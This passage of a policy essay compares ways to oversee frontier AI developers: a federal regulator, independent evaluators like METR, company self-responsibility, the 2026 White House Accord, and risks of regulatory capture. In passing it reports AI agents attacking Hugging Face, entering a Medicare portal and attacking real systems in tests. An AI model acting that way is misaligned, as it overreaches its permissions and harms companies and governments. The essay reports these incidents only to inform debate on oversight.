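TechCentral reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. A law would bind even developers that refuse to join a standards body, and these may be the ones that most need supervision. Voters can also remove a government that accepts too much risk, but not the board of a standards body.

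Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the Indian technology association Nasscom, calls self-regulation necessary but "woefully insufficient", according to People Matters. He argues that competent regulators have made medicines and aviation safer without stopping innovation. He wants binding rules on transparency, incident reporting and accountability for serious harm, but would not require every model to be certified before release. Australia's planned regulator would be one test of this approach.

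A regulator needs money as well as powers. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress published in June 2026, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That would be a great improvement, but by October OpenAI's search of its old logs was costing more than $500,000 a day, which would use up the Center's whole annual budget in less than seven months.

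Politicians can also capture a state body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recommends independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. A president who controlled the tests could delay a model from a company that had criticised him and approve a donor's model with little scrutiny. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this danger, but only Congress could make them secure.

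### Relying on independent non-profits

Organisations such as METR do not sell models or run for election. They can also disagree with one another, so one organisation's error need not become everyone's standard. They have achieved more than one might expect from their size. For example, METR and Redwood's investigation revealed more about the Hugging Face attack than any government had published.

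But a non-profit cannot enter a company uninvited or make it stop anything. A legal dispute could also take up most of a small non-profit's time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating incidents involving several AI companies' agents. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC also plans to compel testimony from METR. Investigators have a legitimate interest in what METR saw, but other non-profits may conclude that if they examine an incident, the government will demand testimony from them too.

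An evaluator that refuses payment from developers can still have financial conflicts. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An evaluator's report could cost a donor with many Anthropic shares a lot of money. Evaluators should therefore publish who funds them and whether their largest donors own shares in AI companies.

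### Leaving each company responsible

Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing them all. According to ETV Bharat, Huang calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and worries that regulation would slow innovation.

There are reasons for this view. Engineers inside a company understand its systems better than any committee does. If all developers use one approved test, they will all miss the same problems, whereas a company with its own methods may notice some of them. The hacking test involved in the Hugging Face attack had many impossible tasks, and it would have done more damage if a standards body had required everyone to use it.

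A joint body could also keep out competitors. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest rivals writing them. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has likewise described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

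These are good reasons to design a joint body carefully, but they do not show that companies can manage without one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed another company, and the one that entered the Medicare portal harmed a government. A developer that bears only part of the harm its mistakes cause will tend to spend too little on preventing them. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each responsible for their own safety when their models attacked real systems during Irregular's tests.

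### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and give both sets of findings to an independent committee of its board.

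The Accord is closest to Zuckerberg and Huang's position, which may explain why both could sign it. Every company remains responsible for its own technology, and no joint body checks the results. But the Accord also includes elements of the other positions. The outside assessors could be non-profits, the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the commitments to become law later.

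AI Central objects that the 308-word document has no enforcement mechanism, named auditors, deadlines or penalties, and that it asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded. The criticism about deadlines is now out of date. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the White House announced on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
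- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have its board committee review compliance.

In February, outsiders will be able to check whether the companies met these dates, though the companies face no announced penalty for missing one. Outsiders will know much less about the quality of the audits unless somebody publishes them.

The promise to hold regular meetings may matter more than the four commitments. Amodei has said the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver before companies could agree on the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety suggests the Accord might in effect provide one. That would be an unreliable basis for cooperation, because a court need not treat a one-page voluntary accord as an exemption from competition law. Somebody has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they illegally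 agreed to slow the improvement of their products.

### How capture happens

Regulatory capture can happen when officials rely on the companies they regulate for expertise, and it rarely requires a bribe. An official who has to choose a pass mark for a hacking test may call the only people who have run it, who work for the companies that must pass. The official then hears more about false alarms that delayed a product than about dangerous models that passed.

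Funding gives developers more direct influence. If five developers each pay a fifth of a body's budget and one threatens to leave, the director has to weigh reporting a finding honestly against protecting the jobs of a fifth of the staff. Career prospects can influence people too. An evaluator on a modest salary may hope to work for OpenAI one day, and will not want to be known there as the person who delayed its best model.

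Capture can also make rules too strict. Suppose every developer has to pay $5 million a year for audits. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The larger company may support the rule even if a cheaper audit would find the same problems. AI Central fears that the Accord will work this way if it becomes law, because the signatories already have the teams it requires. Hassabis's plan would protect many start-ups by exempting models below the frontier, but it would not protect a small company that builds a frontier-class model.

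The best-known study of capture in AI policy asked people what they had seen. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the ways in which industry influences policy in the United States. Four came up most often:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
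| Advocacy | Lobby for or against particular rules | 13 of 17 |
| Academic capture | Influence research, for example by funding it | 10 of 17 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers and the public can learn | 9 of 17 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Their answers help identify where to look for capture, but the counts reflect opinions rather than measured effects, and 17 people are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy. The study does not show that agenda-setting changes policy more than information management does, partly because an expert can easily notice a lobbyist in a meeting but may never learn about a document that a company withheld.

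Specific accusations need the same care. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. More than 1,000 people signed the Center's statement against the company. They include Nobel laureates, but also a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The number of signatures is a measure of distrust and doesn't establish what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for.

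The evidence about a draft federal bill by Anthropic is somewhat better, because the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, the oversight bill before the House, and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies are entitled to draft bills, and a developer may know which duties are practical. But critics could object to the parts about state law only because they had seen the text.

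### Company influence on the EU's code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows how hard it is to prove that access to the drafters changed the result. Independent experts led the work between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access. The companies had their own workshops with the experts, while many other participants could do little more than submit written comments and attend large online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions.

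The European Commission had announced the separate workshops at the start. It explained that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share the minutes with all participants. Developers would have to carry out the measures, which is a fair reason to hear from them in detail. But it does not explain why independent evaluators or victims of AI incidents should not have had similar meetings.

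The text did change in ways some companies wanted. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks developers had to assess, but the third only required them to consider it. Civil society groups objected. However, the drafters could argue that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to dangers specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is common in much weaker systems. The change could therefore have come from lobbying or from an honest reading of the law.

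The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the industry had fully controlled the text, Meta would probably have signed it, though these refusals do not prove that the code is strict enough.

### Telling expertise from pressure

The shared body needs developers' knowledge to write good tests, but it should not let them decide the result. Suppose a developer's engineer says that a proposed hacking test wrongly fails two in five harmless models, and hands over the test runs. An outside evaluator can repeat the runs, and a competitor can say whether its own models have the same problem. If the claim holds up, the body should change the test, even though the change also helps the developer.

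The same company might instead ask in a private meeting for a lower pass mark, offering no evidence beyond a warning about lost investment. If the body agreed, it would be doing the company a favour. The two cases differ in whether other people can check and answer the company's argument, so the body should publish each request, the evidence for it and the reason for its decision. It can withhold dangerous technical details and still disclose that a company asked for a change.

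Selective disclosure is harder to catch. A developer may accurately show that one kind of monitoring would cost $200 million but leave out a cheaper kind that its engineers have already tested. A regulator could read every document it receives and still miss the omission unless it has its own engineers, people from competing companies, or an evaluator who has seen the developer's systems. Keeping the industry at a great distance therefore does not protect the body from capture, and may make its work abstract and hard to use, as some scientific assessments are.

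### A practical test of independence

An outsider can learn most of what they need to know about a body by asking six questions. Who funds it, and could any one funder cripple it by leaving? Who sits on the board? Can people move straight from assessing a company to working for it, or the reverse? Can the body publish a finding that a company dislikes? Can it punish anyone? And can competitors, including those that release open models, join or take part on fair terms?

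| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Authority | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Member companies | Unknown; Hassabis proposed mostly industry | EU budget | UK government | Donors and the UK institute; no payment from AI companies, but some free use of models |
| Board seats | Member companies | Unknown; Hassabis proposed including independent experts and open-source representatives | No company seats; part of the Commission | No company seats; part of a ministry | No company seats known |
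| Staff movement | Rules unknown | Unknown | Staff must declare new jobs for two years after leaving; the Commission can forbid some | Civil service rules limit some later jobs; one researcher has since worked at OpenAI | Founder used to work at OpenAI; rules unknown |
| Right to publish | Publishes its own papers; unknown whether members can block them | Unknown | Yes, but must protect trade secrets | Publishes some results; terms with developers unknown | Depends on the agreement; Anthropic cannot veto findings |
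| Power to sanction | None known | Unknown | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None |
| Entry for rivals and open-model developers | Six members; xAI and DeepSeek are outside | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers probably not in the first round | The law covers every provider of a model with systemic risk, including open ones | Can test open models freely, and unreleased ones by agreement | Can test released models freely, and see inside companies by invitation |

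The EU AI Office has the best answers on paper, including formal independence, but it lacks the developers' knowledge and still learns of many incidents from the companies it supervises. The UK institute and METR are better able to find technical problems than to make anyone fix them. The Forum would make a poor regulator, but it was never meant to be one, and its members' control over it matters less as long as it only helps them exchange warnings.

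Little about the planned Authority is settled, so its founders can still build in protections against capture. They could commit to funding it for five years even if they leave, so that no founder could gain influence by threatening to withdraw its money. People with no financial interest in an AI developer could hold most of the board seats, and a separate committee could appoint them so that the founders don't choose who judges them. Staff could be required to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. These rules would make it harder to recruit engineers, so the Authority would have to pay well to compensate.

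It could also publish its findings without a member's approval, after giving that member a short time to point out security risks. Smaller developers and those that release open models could vote on the standards that would apply to them, and pay fees in proportion to their revenue. These measures do not require a new law.

Punishing members is harder without the state. The Authority could expel a company, but the company would lose little unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. A regulator could solve this by accepting the Authority's tests as evidence while keeping its own power to repeat them, reject them and block a release. Companies would still help design the tests, but they could not escape a bad result by leaving the Authority.
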